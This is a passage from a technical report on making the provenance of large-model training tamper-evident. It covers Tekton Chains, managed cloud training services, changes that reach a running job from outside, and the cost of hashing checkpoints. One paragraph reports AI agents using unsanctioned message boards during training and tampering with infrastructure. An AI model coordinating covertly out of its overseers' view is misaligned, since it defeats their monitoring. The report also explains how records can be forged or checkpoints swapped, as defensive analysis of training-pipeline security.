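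Chains identifies a run's outputs by the names of its results, a method Tekton's *SLSA Provenance* calls type hinting. A result whose name ends in IMAGE_DIGEST holds the digest of a container image, and one whose name ends in ARTIFACT_OUTPUTS holds the address and digest of any other file, such as a checkpoint. In the newest record format, Chains lists an ARTIFACT_OUTPUTS result as an output only if the step also sets a flag on it, and otherwise lists it as a byproduct. A training team could flag the final checkpoint and leave the earlier ones as byproducts.

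The tutorial also shows how easily this convention can fail. Its published record has a valid signature but lists no output. The pipeline puts "sha1:" in front of a digest that already begins with "sha256:". Chains expects one algorithm name followed by a valid hexadecimal value, so it probably discarded the result. The correct digest appears only in the details of the Kaniko task. The tutorial's verification command still succeeds because it checks an empty file with the artifact comparison turned off. A team that copied this setup for model weights would produce signed records that a verifier could not match to any weights.

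### Fields from the cluster and fields from the steps

| Field | Where Chains gets it | Can the job's code falsify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Images that ran the steps | The run's status | No |
| Scripts and arguments of the steps | The run object | No, but a script can call files that the record omits |
| Start time, finish time and success | The run's status | No |
| Parameters | The run object, as the user submitted it | No, but the job may ignore them |
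| builder.id | Chains' settings | No |
| Origin of the pipeline's definition | Tekton's own controllers, if an administrator enables it | No |
| Output addresses and digests | Results that the steps write | Yes |
| Source commit and dataset digest | Results that the steps write, or parameters | Yes for results; a parameter may not match what the job used |

These answers assume that the job's code cannot edit run objects through the Kubernetes API. They also describe only the end of the run, because Chains works from a snapshot. It would miss a shell that somebody opened in a step's container halfway through.

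Tekton's documentation contains examples of the last two rows. A sample step called "dummy-clone" prints a repository address and a commit without fetching any code, and one called "dummy-build" prints an image digest without building anything. Chains accepts both as descriptions of what the run used and produced.

The provenance can also omit inputs. The tutorial's record lists two dependencies, the container images that ran the steps, and marks the list as incomplete. It omits the Alpine Linux image that Kaniko downloaded during the build, although the finished image is that Alpine image plus one short text file. A dataset that a training script downloads at run time would also be missing unless a step reported it.

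Every Tekton Chains installation uses the builder.id https://tekton.dev/chains/v2 by default. A company with a research cluster and a release cluster should therefore set a different builder.id on each. Otherwise, only the signing keys distinguish the two clusters.

Input digests are more reliable when the steps do not supply them. Tekton's own controller can fetch a pipeline's definition from a Git repository, and Chains can record the exact version it fetched. A verifier can then look up any image or dataset digests in that definition. In the tutorial's record, the field for this version is empty because the user loaded the pipeline directly into the cluster.

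Tekton can also check a signature on the definition before running it. Tekton's *Trusted Resources* describes this as an alpha feature that stops the run if the check fails. Red Hat's *Complete Trusted Resources (TEP-0091) implementation* is a plan to finish the feature for Red Hat's own product, and it lists all the work as still to do.

### Signing the results inside the pod

The results pass through the TaskRun object before Chains reads them, and anyone who can write to the object's status could change them there. Tekton's developers have a design that would close this gap with SPIFFE, a standard for giving running programs an identity, and SPIRE, software that issues those identities. Tekton's documentation of the design describes these steps:

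1. When a TaskRun's pod is ready, the Tekton controller registers the pod's identity with a SPIRE server.
2. After the steps finish, Tekton's small program inside the pod asks the SPIRE agent on that machine for a certificate and a private key.
3. The program signs the results and adds the signatures and the certificate to the TaskRun.
4. Chains checks the signatures before it builds the provenance.

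The documentation still carries a warning that SPIRE support is "not yet functional". The developers have finished the first of four phases, a SPIRE client, and begun the second, its configuration. Signing results and the check in Chains come after that.

Google's *distroless builds are now slsa 2* (2021) announced that the company's minimal container images had reached SLSA 2, with a script in one of the build steps writing the image digests. Google's next goal was SLSA 3, which it said would require isolated builds and provenance that users could not falsify. FRSCA, a reference build system based on Tekton Chains, lists non-falsifiable provenance as in progress. Tekton (2023) presented Chains as a route to Level 2, and the security self-assessment claims only the building blocks for Level 3.

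Finishing the SPIRE work would give a training team limited extra protection. It would stop anyone from changing a result after the pod had reported it, but Tekton's program would still sign whatever value the steps wrote, including a forged dataset digest. Permission settings can already block most of the tampering that SPIRE is meant to prevent, provided that only Tekton's controllers can write to run status.

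### Two demonstrations with small models

Sigstore's "SLSA for Models" project has a Google Cloud version that trains a model in a Tekton pipeline and signs the provenance record with Chains. It trains on CPUs and keeps the signing key in a cluster secret. In 2024, Sigstore described the project as a proof of concept. The project's examples train a classifier on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs, with either TensorFlow or PyTorch.

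The project's instructions list support for training that needs GPUs or takes several hours as future work. Support was also incomplete for models saved as a directory of files, as large checkpoints usually are. Sigstore's signing work has progressed since then, and *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) can sign with hardware devices, private Sigstore servers and several kinds of workload identity. That release describes SLSA for models as a separate project, with the same two platforms as in 2024, GitHub Actions and Google Cloud.

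The other demonstration comes from a project that packages models as container artifacts. In *Demo 3*, a Python script loads data, trains a model, computes its accuracy and pushes the result to a container registry, where Chains signs and attests it. The code and instructions are in *demo20240704-mltrain-as-oci* (tarilabs, 2024). Chains produces one attestation for the task and another for the whole pipeline. Tekton advises against publishing both, because a reader would find two attestations for the same artifact.

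According to the instructions, the record identifies the exact dataset. The user names the dataset with a tag, "ml-iris:data", which could point to other data later, so any exact digest in the record probably comes from one of the task's own steps. The signing arrangements are also typical of a demonstration. The key is not backed by a transparency log, and each new setup creates a new key pair, so the verifier has to replace the public key.

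This demonstration has not led to a product feature either. The Demo 3 page still has a note to revise its summary. Red Hat's *Effort to asses and incorporate Model Signing capability in Tekton Chains*, a plan to explore Sigstore's model signing for Chains, has the status "To Do".

Both demonstrations run the training inside a step, so Chains has direct access to the training container's image, command and times. That works because the models are small enough for one pod.

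### A step that launches a distributed job

Tekton creates one pod for each TaskRun, and a pod runs on one machine. The pretraining job needs 64 machines, so it cannot run inside a TaskRun. A step can instead create a TrainJob, wait for it to finish and write the last checkpoint's digest as a result. That step is a launcher, so its record has the same weakness as one from a CI workflow that submits training to a cluster.

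Chains would accurately record the step's image, script and duration. If the script contains the TrainJob's definition, the record includes the whole request. If the script reads the definition from a file, the record may include only the file's name. In both cases, the record omits the 64 training pods, their images, their restarts and any change in their GPUs.

A waiting step also undermines SLSA's reason for accepting an output digest from the build's own code, because an attacker no longer needs control of the job to falsify the digest. An attacker who can write to the checkpoint folder but has no access to the Tekton run can replace the weights before the step hashes them. The signed record then pairs the approved request with the attacker's weights.

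Waiting for 30 days also causes practical problems. Tekton stops a run after an hour by default. If the machine running the waiting step fails, the TaskRun fails while the training continues. A retry might then start a second job or attach to an existing job that has the expected name.

Teams that use Kubeflow Pipelines, a popular tool for machine-learning workflows, often end up with this design. The Kubeflow Pipelines component library includes a launcher that creates a PyTorch training job, waits for it and can delete it afterwards. Deleting the job removes the Kubernetes objects that an auditor would want. By default, Kubeflow Pipelines runs on Argo Workflows, and Chains does not sign those runs because it watches only Tekton's objects. The kfp-tekton port runs the workflows on Tekton instead, so Chains can sign the launcher's task, but the record still does not cover the training pods.

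### Running the training as the task itself

For a job that fits on one machine, the best solution is to follow the demonstrations and run torchrun as a step, with all 8 GPUs in the TaskRun's pod. This requires almost nothing beyond moving the job into Tekton, and it suits many fine-tuning jobs, which adapt an existing model with a smaller dataset. But the pretraining job would take more than five years on one such machine.

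A pipeline can also start 64 TaskRuns in parallel, each running its own copy of torchrun. The pipeline-level record can then cover every training container. The setting that makes Chains read results from the individual TaskRuns is off by default, so an administrator may have to turn it on.

The team would have to give up or rebuild much of what Kubernetes' training tools provide. Tekton was designed for build steps and does not reserve 64 machines as a group or restart a whole group after one failure. The pods also need a way to find one another, which JobSet normally sets up.

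The record would also be too large to store in Kubernetes annotations. In the tutorial's format, a task takes up to about 2 kilobytes, so 64 tasks need roughly 130 kilobytes. Chains stores both the record and a signed copy, which together would take about 400 kilobytes after encoding. Kubernetes allows 256 kilobytes of annotations per object, so the team would have to use a registry or a storage bucket.

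Results have tighter limits, which *TEP-0164* (vdemeester, 2026), a draft proposal to add external storage to Tekton, gives as 4 and 12 kilobytes. If each of the 512 ranks saves its own piece of a checkpoint, the SHA-256 digests alone take 32 kilobytes. The job therefore needs to write the digests to a file and report only that file's digest. The team must keep the file with the checkpoint, since a verifier needs it to check the pieces.

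### Letting a trusted controller report the job

The alternative is to leave the job in JobSet or Kubeflow and replace the waiting step with a controller that researchers can't change. Tekton supports this through custom tasks, which run in a site's own controller instead of a pod. The controller creates the training job, follows it from start to finish, and writes its images, restarts and resource changes to a file, along with the digests of the checkpoint's pieces. It then returns the file's digest as a result. The pipeline copies that digest into its own results, where Chains reads and signs it.

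This takes more engineering work than any other option here. The controller needs all the abilities of the Kubernetes signer described earlier. It is also part of the trusted set, so a mistake in its code can put false information into every record. Chains provides the record's format, signing and storage, which are the easier parts to build.

Chains also treats the controller's results like results from a researcher's step. A verifier can't distinguish them from the provenance alone, so the builder.id's documentation has to state which pipelines use the controller. The site should run those pipelines under a separate builder.id and key, because a researcher could otherwise write an ordinary step that returns a result with the same name.

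A site that already uses Tekton for its other builds benefits from this arrangement because its verifiers can check models and software with the same tools. There is less reason to install Tekton only for training, since the site's own controller could sign the record directly, which would keep Tekton's controllers and Chains out of the trusted set.

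## Managed cloud training services as the build platform

A company that runs its own Slurm or Kubernetes cluster has to protect the scheduler from its researchers, and it usually has to write the signer too. Cloud providers sell training as a service, where they run the scheduler and the customer only describes the job. The provider's systems closely match SLSA's control plane because customers can't log in to them and they set up each job's machines.

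The three largest cloud providers each offer a managed training service. Amazon Web Services (AWS) has SageMaker training jobs, Microsoft has Azure Machine Learning, and Google has a service still widely known as Vertex AI custom training. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform serverless training overview* uses the newer name and describes a fully managed service that handles queuing, logging and monitoring.

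On SageMaker, a managed version of the pretraining job could go like this:

1. The researcher sends a request that names a container image, the data sources, the hyperparameters, the number and type of machines, and a role, which is the set of cloud permissions the job will have.
2. SageMaker starts new machines for the job.
3. In one of its input modes, SageMaker copies the data from S3, Amazon's storage service, to the machines.
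4. It starts the container and, as AWS's *How Amazon SageMaker Provides Training Information* explains, gives it the hyperparameters as a file.
5. When training ends, SageMaker uploads the model to the customer's S3 bucket and shuts down the machines.

The provider of a managed training service moves both the data and the model, which Slurm and Kubernetes normally don't do. It could compute a digest of each while moving them, so the training script could not supply a false one. The script could still ignore the copied data and download a poisoned dataset from elsewhere. SageMaker's network isolation setting prevents this by blocking the container's network access, except to the other machines in the job. The data then has to come from the sources in the request or from the container image, and a verifier can check both.

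SageMaker doesn't compute these digests today. Some customers keep their data on a shared file system that the job reads directly, so SageMaker makes no copy to hash.

### What can change after the job starts

Managed training services allow far fewer edits to a job than Slurm or Kubernetes do. AWS's *UpdateTrainingJob* lists everything a customer can change in a running SageMaker job: the profiling settings, how long the machines stay available afterwards, and whether remote debugging is on. The image, data sources and hyperparameters are fixed. Azure's command-line tool can update only a job's tags and properties, according to Microsoft's *az ml job* reference. Google's interface for custom jobs can create, read, cancel and delete a job but cannot edit one.

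A researcher therefore can't point a waiting job at a different folder or reduce its number of GPUs partway through, as they could on some clusters. But the training script can still read a settings file that somebody edits during the run.

The provider also changes running jobs when machines fail. Google Cloud describes its restart rules in *Understand the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform serverless training service*. If a worker machine needs maintenance, Google restarts the worker on another machine. If the training code crashes with an error that may be temporary, Google restarts that worker up to five times, then retries the whole job up to three times. Google advises customers to save a checkpoint at least every four hours in long jobs so that restarted workers can resume from it. A single job on 64 machines could include dozens of restarts, each from a checkpoint that the training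 code selects.

Two of Google's status values could also mislead a signer. Google starts the code on each machine as soon as that machine is ready but marks the job as running only when all of them are, so some ranks may have started before the recorded time. Google marks the job as succeeded when its primary worker exits without an error, and then shuts down the other workers, so a "succeeded" status is weak evidence about the other 63 machines.

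SageMaker records each job's status changes, including interruptions when AWS reclaims discounted machines. It also stops any job that exceeds its maximum run time, so a long pretraining run may take several jobs, each with its own provenance.

### Shells and debuggers

All three services let customers open a shell in a running job.

| | SageMaker | Google | Azure Machine Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
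| Type of access | A session through AWS Systems Manager, a remote administration service | A shell in the browser | SSH to a service inside the container |
| Which machines | Any machine in the job | Any machine in the job | Any machine in the job |
| When the customer enables it | At the start or during the run | When creating the job | When setting up the container's SSH service |
| Record of what people type | Optional, and set up by the customer | None described in Google's guide to the shell | None described in the command reference |

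AWS's *Amazon SageMaker provides model training container access for debugging purposes* (2023) presents shell access to the training container as a way to diagnose a stuck job, fix the script and run it again. The same access is enough to overwrite a checkpoint during a release run. According to Google Cloud's *Monitor and debug training with an interactive shell*, Google Cloud's shell has the credentials of the account that runs the training code. Someone other than the submitter can open it if they have permission to create, view and cancel jobs, plus permission to use the job's account if the customer attached a custom one. The submitter's name therefore doesn't establish who accessed the job.

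On SageMaker, the customer chooses whether to log debugging sessions, and the logs go to the customer's own storage. AWS publishes a sample policy that restricts remote debugging. Its label begins with "Deny", but it is an allow rule that lets users create and update jobs only when remote debugging is off. AWS combines all of a user's permissions, so a user with a second, broader policy could still turn debugging on. An explicit deny rule is safer, and so is network isolation, which blocks debugging sessions altogether. On Google's service, the shell needs bash, so a release image without bash gives some extra protection if somebody enables the shell by mistake.

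Turning off the provider's shell does not rule out every remote connection. Microsoft describes a way to debug Azure pipelines in which the training script logs its network address, starts a debugging program and waits for an engineer to connect. The engineer can step through the code as it runs, and a debugger normally also lets them change values in memory. The connection goes straight to the script, so the provider's job record may not show it. The same technique works on any service whose network lets the engineer reach the container. A record that lists remote debugging as off is good evidence that the provider's own feature was off, but a verifier also needs to know the job's network settings.

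### Machines that pass from one job to the next

A large part of the case for managed services is that they can run jobs on fresh machines, which hold nothing from earlier jobs. SageMaker uses new machines by default, but AWS's *Reduce ML Model Training Job startup time by up to 8x* (2022) introduced warm pools, which keep a job's machines available for the customer's next job.

A warm pool can include a persistent cache. AWS's *SageMaker AI Managed Warm Pools* suggests using it for Python packages and checkpoint information, and says customers are fully responsible for its contents. An earlier job could plant a modified package there, much as the TanStack attackers planted files in a build cache. The earlier job's record names the job that reused its machines, so a verifier who looks only at the later job's record could miss the reuse.

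Azure's clusters can also reuse machines. In a sample configuration from Microsoft, Azure keeps idle machines for 30 minutes before releasing them, and another job may start on them during that time. Even if Azure starts a new container for each job, the machine underneath is the same. Release jobs should run on a cluster that no other jobs use, with warm pools or idle time turned off.

### What the job record contains

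AWS's *DescribeTrainingJob* documents the record that SageMaker keeps for each job. The record includes the image, command, environment variables, hyperparameters, data locations, machines, role, start and end times, and the model's location in S3. It contains most of what a provenance record needs for its external parameters, and the training code can't edit it.

The record's main omission is digests. It gives the S3 paths of the data and the model, but anyone with write access to those paths can change the files later. The image can have the same problem, because the request can name it by a tag instead of a digest. In a sample log entry from AWS, the image is "kmeans:latest".

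Some fields also come from the job itself. For example, the training code emits the final metrics, so it can falsify them.

Azure's record covers code better. According to Microsoft, it includes the executed code and the software environment, along with metrics, logs and files the job produced. In Microsoft's sample job, the user submits a source folder with the job. A signer can compare the recorded copy with the approved commit, which a Slurm signer can't do if the batch script contains only a path. However, the folder comes from the researcher, so the copy doesn't by itself show that anyone reviewed the code. It also excludes code that the job downloads while running.

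Users can change the display name, description and tags in Azure's record of a job through the web interface, according to Microsoft. These fields are unsuitable for storing an approved commit or a dataset digest because users can edit them, as they can a Slurm comment.

### Lineage and audit logs

SageMaker also offers lineage tracking, which stores links between datasets, jobs and models as a graph. Customers can write to this graph, even though it looks like provenance. AWS's *Actions*, a list of the requests that SageMaker accepts, includes AddAssociation, which creates a link between two items. Anyone with permission to make that request could connect a model to a dataset that it never used. Google's metadata store for machine learning also accepts entries from customers. Lineage helps a team find its own work, but a signer shouldn't copy from it without checking.

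Audit logs are better evidence because the provider writes them. CloudTrail, AWS's logging service, records who made each SageMaker request, from which network address and when. AWS's *Logging and monitoring* gives the creation of a training job as an example of a recorded request. If several people share a role, the log may name only the role. AWS's *Monitoring and auditing with CloudTrail* (2026) describes an optional feature that adds the individual user.

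CloudTrail is more useful for some questions about the pretraining job than for others:

- **Did somebody turn on remote debugging and turn it off again?** The job record has one field for this setting, which may show only its latest value. CloudTrail logs each update request by default, so an auditor can find both changes.
- **Did somebody replace a checkpoint in S3?** CloudTrail treats reading and writing files as data events, which it doesn't log unless the customer asks and pays for it. By default, the swap would leave no entry.
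- **Who submitted the job a year ago?** CloudTrail's built-in history can't be edited, but it covers only 90 days. For a 30-day job, the entry for the submission disappears about 60 days after training ends. Customers can keep entries for longer by sending them to an S3 bucket, but their administrators may then be able to delete them.

Google keeps similar logs of administrative requests for 400 days by default, and Microsoft keeps them for 90 days. On all three clouds, a signer should collect the entries while the job runs instead of relying on someone to find them later.

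In SageMaker's newer training sessions, AWS could log much more than it puts in the customer's log. A client controls a session by sending training operations through AWS's interface, so AWS receives each one directly. According to AWS, CloudTrail can log these operations if the customer turns on data events, but it hides their contents and keeps only identifiers such as the session's name and the operation's sequence number. An auditor can therefore count the operations but can't tell what they did. Each operation is also an outside influence on the run, so L3 provenance would have to include its contents or at least a digest of them.

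### Whether the provider signs anything

None of this produces a signed statement that an outsider can check against a model. SageMaker's job record has no signature field, and Google's and Microsoft's guides to their training services describe no signed provenance. AWS can sign hourly summaries of CloudTrail's log files so that a customer can detect later edits to the files, but those signatures don't verify the model's weights.

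Vandendriessche and colleagues write that commercial platforms such as SageMaker, Google Colab and Kaggle Notebooks have no native support for provenance tracking or supply chain integrity, so all trust rests on the developer. For SageMaker, this is only partly right. The service automatically records the image, parameters and times of every job, and AWS generates this record itself, so a developer can't quietly change it. The researchers are right that SageMaker offers no cryptographic evidence. A customer can show an outsider a copy of the job record, but the outsider can't confirm that it came from AWS or that it belongs to the model in question. The paper doesn't assess Google's managed training service or Azure Machine Learning, which have the same limitation.

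Google already solves the equivalent problem for software with Cloud Build, its service for building container images and other packages. Cloud Build generates SLSA provenance that lists the source, the build steps and the digest of the result. Google signs the provenance with a key that customers can't use, and anyone with Google's public key can verify it. Microsoft's GitHub offers something similar for builds on GitHub Actions.

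The company could therefore build its training image in Cloud Build and get strong evidence of the image's origin, but running that image on Google's training service would give it no comparable evidence about the weights. Training inside Cloud Build isn't an option for large models, because a build there can last at most a day.

In *Same same but also different*, Chuvakin (2025), a security advisor at Google Cloud, gives one reason for the gap. He writes that adapting SLSA to AI means dealing with long, resource-intensive training, which often consists of improvised steps that no central configuration records. He recommends capturing metadata in a tamper-evident way while the model is being made. Long runs make restarts and interventions harder to describe, but they don't explain why the providers don't sign the facts they already record.

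### Managed clusters are a different case

Providers also rent out whole clusters, sometimes under the same product name as their training jobs. SageMaker covers both training jobs and HyperPod, a service for long-lived clusters that run Slurm or Kubernetes. With HyperPod, AWS supplies the machines and replaces faulty ones, but the customer's engineers administer the cluster. They can use the SageMaker API to add, reboot, replace and delete machines, or attach storage to them.

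On such a cluster, the researcher submits the pretraining job to the cluster's own scheduler with sbatch or kubectl. The job bypasses SageMaker's job interface, so SageMaker creates no job record and CloudTrail doesn't log the submission. AWS can attest that it created 64 machines for the customer, but it has no first-hand access to the batch script, the image or the hyperparameters.

Hosted Kubernetes services, such as Amazon's EKS and Google's GKE, split control between the provider and the customer. The provider runs the API server and its database, so the customer's engineers can't bypass the audit log by writing directly to the database. But the customer still chooses who can edit Jobs, which webhooks rewrite them and which add-ons run. Hosted Slurm services can similarly run the controller while the customer controls the compute machines. A signer for any of these services needs the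 measures described for Slurm and Kubernetes, and the provider is one more party to trust.

The cases differ in who controls the software that accepts the job and starts the container. If the customer can reconfigure that software, the customer is running the build platform on rented machines. A builder.id that names only "SageMaker" doesn't identify which case applies, because the name covers both.

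### What L2 and L3 would require

| Question | Managed training job | Managed cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Is the signer outside the tenant's control? | The provider's control plane is, but it signs nothing | Depends on how the customer configures the scheduler |
| Does it have first-hand access to the facts? | The request, image, machines and times, and often the data and model as it copies them | The provider: only the machines. The scheduler: the request, machines and times |
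| Is the key out of reach of the job's code? | There is no key yet, but the provider could keep one in its own systems | Yes, if the customer keeps the signer on a separate machine |
| Does the record include later influence? | Partly: edits and the provider's shell setting, but not necessarily what people do in a shell or through their own debugger | Partly: the same gaps as on a customer's own cluster |

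A provider wouldn't have to add much to reach L2, because it already generates the facts on a hosted platform. It would need to add the model's digest to the record, put the record in SLSA's format, sign it with a key that customers can't use, and publish the public key and a builder.id. The provider could compute the digest during the upload at the end of the job, when it is already reading the files.

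Customers don't have to wait for this. SLSA accepts a generator that reads its data directly from the platform, so a company could run its own signing service in a separate cloud account:

1. The service follows each release job through the provider's interface and saves the job record and audit entries.
2. When the job ends, it reads the model from the output bucket and computes the digest. The bucket should keep old versions of files, so that the service can detect whether somebody replaced the model after the upload.
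3. It signs the record with a key that neither researchers nor the job's role can use.

Such a service can reasonably claim L2, but the company is then part of the build platform along with the provider. The builder.id has to name the company's service because the company has no authority to sign for AWS or Google. A verifier outside the company has to trust its administrators not to forge the record, which they couldn't do if the provider signed it. Either way, the verifier also has to trust the provider's staff and hardware.

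L3 would take more work, mostly on isolation and outside influence. The provider would have to offer a locked-down type of job with these properties:

- Each job gets new machines, with no warm pool or shared cache.
- The job has no shell, and its network allows no incoming debugging connections. Otherwise the provenance has to list each session as an external parameter.
- The provenance includes every accepted change to the job. For verifiers' sake it should also include each restart, with the digest of the checkpoint the job resumed from.
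- The job's role can't obtain the provider's signature, even if the training code steals the role's credentials.

Locked-down jobs would need their own builder.id, and ordinary jobs could stay at L2. SageMaker customers can already choose most of these restrictions, but they can't get AWS's signature confirming that a particular job ran under them.

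## Changes that reach a job without going through the scheduler

Suppose nobody edits the pretraining job after submission and nobody opens a shell on its 64 machines. In the second week, a colleague changes a configuration file on shared storage, intending the change for another project. Two days later a GPU fails, the job restarts, and all 512 ranks load the changed file. The scheduler's record still lists the right script, image, machines and times, but it doesn't include the configuration change, so a reader would be wrong about how the company trained the model after the restart.

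Changes to a submitted job fall into three classes:

- Control-plane requests are edits through Slurm or Kubernetes commands or a cloud provider's interface. The control plane receives each one, so it can refuse it or log it.
- Node actions take place on a machine that runs the job, such as an SSH login, a cloud debugging session or a root user's change to a process. The scheduler may have no entry for them, but the platform's software on that machine can block or log them.
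- Input changes alter something the job reads, such as a file, a container image or a checkpoint. The person making the change needs no access to the job or its machines, and any trace is in the system that stores the input.

Input changes are the hardest for a scheduler to record, because a job request mostly contains names, and the contents behind a name can change. Even SLSA L3 does not close this gap, because it allows the list of dependencies to be incomplete and the build to use the network. SLSA treats a ban on network access as a possible future requirement, since it would mean substantial changes to platforms and individual builds.

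### Documented interference with training

In October 2024 ByteDance, TikTok's owner, confirmed that it had fired an intern for malicious interference with model training (Rogelberg, 2024). The company said the interference took place that summer and did not affect its online operations or other commercial projects (TechNode, 2024). Wang and Jin, of the news site Shine, describe an internal memo from November that accused the intern of tampering with code in June and July out of dissatisfaction with the allocation of resources, and of disrupting one research project.

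Online posts claimed that the incident had affected more than 8,000 GPU cards and cost millions of dollars, but ByteDance called those claims exaggerated. Some headlines put the damage at $10 million. ByteDance sued for 8 million yuan, or about $1.1 million, according to Insurance Journal's *China’s ByteDance Seeks $1.1M in Damages From Ex-Intern in AI Breach Case* (2024). The method is also uncertain. it-daily's *Alleged damage of 10 million dollars* describes a recording that supposedly contained an admission of uploading malicious code, and a GitHub page from the same day that called the recording fake. These reports don't mention a judgment, so the code tampering remains the company's allegation.

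*Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) presents a system that checks models and datasets as a GPU loads them, and attributes the ByteDance incident to missing checks of this kind. The public accounts mention altered code but not where it was, so they don't support such a specific diagnosis. If the intern edited files in a shared folder, a digest in the job request could have exposed the change, but the digest would still have matched if the intern altered a running process.

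According to Redwood Research, a safety research organization, OpenAI has described AI agents that used unsanctioned message boards in training from May 2026. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) discusses infrastructure tampering in the same episode. A shared message board lets concurrent jobs influence one another, which L3's isolation rule forbids, and a record of each job's submission would not show that influence.

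### What to check for each kind of input

An extra worker belongs in this table because the other ranks read the results it sends.

| Change | When it takes effect | Who can usually make it | Trace | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited code or configuration on shared storage | At the next start, or at once for files the job rereads | Anyone with write access to the folder, often the whole team | A modification time, which the file's owner can reset | A read-only snapshot, with its digest in the request |
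| Image tag moved to another image | When a machine next pulls the image | Anyone who can push to the registry | The registry's log, if it keeps one | The image's digest in the request |
| New version of a package fetched at start | At the next start | The package's publisher | The installer's output in the job's log | Packages built into the image, or a list of required hashes |
| Changed data behind a dataset's name | When the job reads that part | The dataset's owner or host | The host's version history, if there is one | A private copy, with a digest for every file |
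| New setting in a remote store | The next time the job polls the store | Anyone who can write to the store | The store's change history, if it has one | Settings at a reviewed commit, or a log of each change in the provenance |
| Replaced checkpoint | At the next restart | The job's own account, and often the researcher | The storage system's log, if the site turns it on | Write-once storage, and a digest check before loading |
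| Extra worker | When the group of workers next forms | Anyone whose programs can reach the job's network | The launcher's log | Authenticated admission on a private network |

Most of these changes take effect when the job starts, and a long job starts many times, so a check that runs only before the first start would miss changes that take effect at later ones. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), by Lablup, which makes cluster-management software, analyzed a pretraining campaign on a cluster with 504 GPUs, almost the size of the one in the example. Failures caused 14 downtimes in 55 days, which would be about 8 in a 30-day run. The operators also ran 224 multi-machine sessions in 73 days, or about 3 a day, although some were probably failed attempts to restart. Larger runs fail more often. *BitSnap* (2025) reports 2 machine crashes a day for Meta's OPT model and 8 a day for Llama 3.1.

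### Code, images and packages

Python reads most of a program's files when the program starts, so an edit on shared storage usually has no effect until a restart. But the 64 machines don't all start at the same instant, so an edit made during startup could leave some of them with the old code and others with the new.

A read-only snapshot of the folder keeps later edits from reaching the job. The platform should take the snapshot, compare it with the approved commit and mount it in place of the live folder. If the researcher takes the snapshot, its digest identifies the contents but doesn't show that they match the reviewed code.

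The platform also has to confirm that the mount worked. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training models with reinforcement learning, describes how a mount can fail without an attacker. Inside a container, a path that seems to lead to the shared volume can actually lead to the container's local disk. A job can then train from an outdated checkpoint left there, and a record that lists only the path would look normal. The guide recommends checking that the path is on the network volume before any large download or checkpoint write. On a release cluster, the node daemon should make this check and report the mounts to the signer, because the job's own code could report them falsely.

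Moving an image tag can also split a job across different versions of the image. According to the documentation for Prowler, a cloud security tool, machines that pull an image at different times may get different versions if someone pushes a new one in between. In the pretraining job, ranks with different libraries would then exchange results at every step. Naming the image by digest prevents this, and a digest works anywhere Kubernetes accepts a pod specification, including a Job's template, according to Google Cloud's *Using container image digests in Kubernetes manifests*.

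The image's digest doesn't cover anything a startup script adds to the running container. Many batch scripts run pip, Python's package installer, before training. Unless the script specifies exact versions, a restart can install a new release, so the publisher of any package the script installs can change the job without knowing the job exists. After an attack like the one on TanStack, a job could automatically install a malicious release.

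Pip's require-hashes option makes it reject any file whose hash isn't on a list. Sigstore's developers use it to install their own development tools, as PyPI's *A tool for signing and verifying ML models* shows. The list must also include all the named packages' dependencies, so it takes some effort to maintain. It is simpler to install the packages when the platform builds the image. One digest then covers them all, and the training job doesn't need access to a package registry.

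### Datasets and remote settings

Some public datasets are only lists of web addresses. Gan and Ghodsi cite earlier research showing that someone who acquires an expired domain from such a list can change the data that later users download. The dataset's name and the list stay the same.

How long a job is exposed depends on how it reads its data. In Lablup's cluster, each machine loaded about 200 gigabytes of checkpoint and training data into memory over roughly 25 minutes at the start of a session, then read almost nothing from shared storage. A job that streams data over the network is exposed for all 30 days. If the data is too large to copy to each machine, the platform can keep a private copy on storage that researchers can't write to, and put the digest of the copy's file list in the request.

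Sentry can check data while a job streams it. It hashes each example on the GPU and adds the hashes in a way that doesn't depend on their order, so shuffling doesn't change the total. In tests on small image and text datasets with 32 examples per batch, the checks took 13% and 5% of data-processing time, compared with 41% and 76% on a CPU. But Sentry compares the total with the signed value only after it has processed all the data. In a pretraining run that reads its data once, a mismatch would show up only at the end, so a team would need to sign and check the data in smaller parts.

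If a training script polls a remote store for settings, those settings can change the run without a restart, and the script's own log of them is written by the researcher's code. Engineers who need to adjust a release run in progress can send each change through the signing service, which records the value, the time and the person, then passes the change to the job.

### Checkpoints and the time needed to hash them

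Write-once storage prevents files from being overwritten or deleted for a set period. This protects existing checkpoints, but someone with write access can still add a new one to the folder, and many training scripts resume from the newest checkpoint they find. The platform should therefore choose the checkpoint for each restart, record its digest, and have a component outside the researcher's control check the files against that digest before the job loads them.

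*INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a similar check in a project that trained a model on machines spread across the internet. Each machine that generated training examples downloaded the latest weights, computed their SHA-256 digest and compared it with a reference value from the training machines. If the two differed, the machine discarded the weights and waited for the next version. This caught corruption in transit, but it could not expose a problem that began on the training machines, since the reference came from them too. For a restart, the reference has to come from outside the job.

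With a checkpoint every hour, the 30-day run saves 720 checkpoints. If each of the 512 ranks writes one file per checkpoint, that makes 368,640 files. Their SHA-256 digests take up about 24 megabytes as text, which is too much for most provenance formats but trivial for a storage bucket. The model-signing format from OpenSSF, the Open Source Security Foundation, puts the digests of all the files in one list and signs the list. With one list per checkpoint, the run's provenance needs only 720 digests, one for each list, or about 46 kilobytes.

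Larger checkpoints take longer to hash. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a checkpoint of a 70-billion-parameter model takes up about 840 gigabytes, or 12 bytes per parameter, because it includes two extra numbers per parameter for the optimizer. Lablup's data fits this ratio. Sixty machines each wrote about 20 gigabytes per checkpoint, or 1.2 terabytes in total, for a 102-billion-parameter model. At this ratio, a 5-terabyte checkpoint would belong to a model with roughly 400 billion parameters.

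The next table scales up Sigstore's benchmarks for signing a 14-gigabyte model. Sigstore made each measurement once, so the results are rough.

| Where the hashing runs | Time for 14 GB | Estimated time for 5 TB |
|---|---|---|
| One machine with 2 virtual processors | About 2 minutes | 12 hours |
| One machine with 48, hashing serially | 12.2 seconds | 73 minutes |
| One machine with 48, hashing in parallel | 2.1 seconds | 12 minutes |
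| 64 such machines, each hashing its own share in parallel | | 12 seconds |

A signing service would fall further behind with every checkpoint if it ran on a small virtual machine, or if it ran on the larger machine and hashed serially. With parallel hashing, the larger machine would be busy for about a fifth of each hour, or 150 hours over the whole run.

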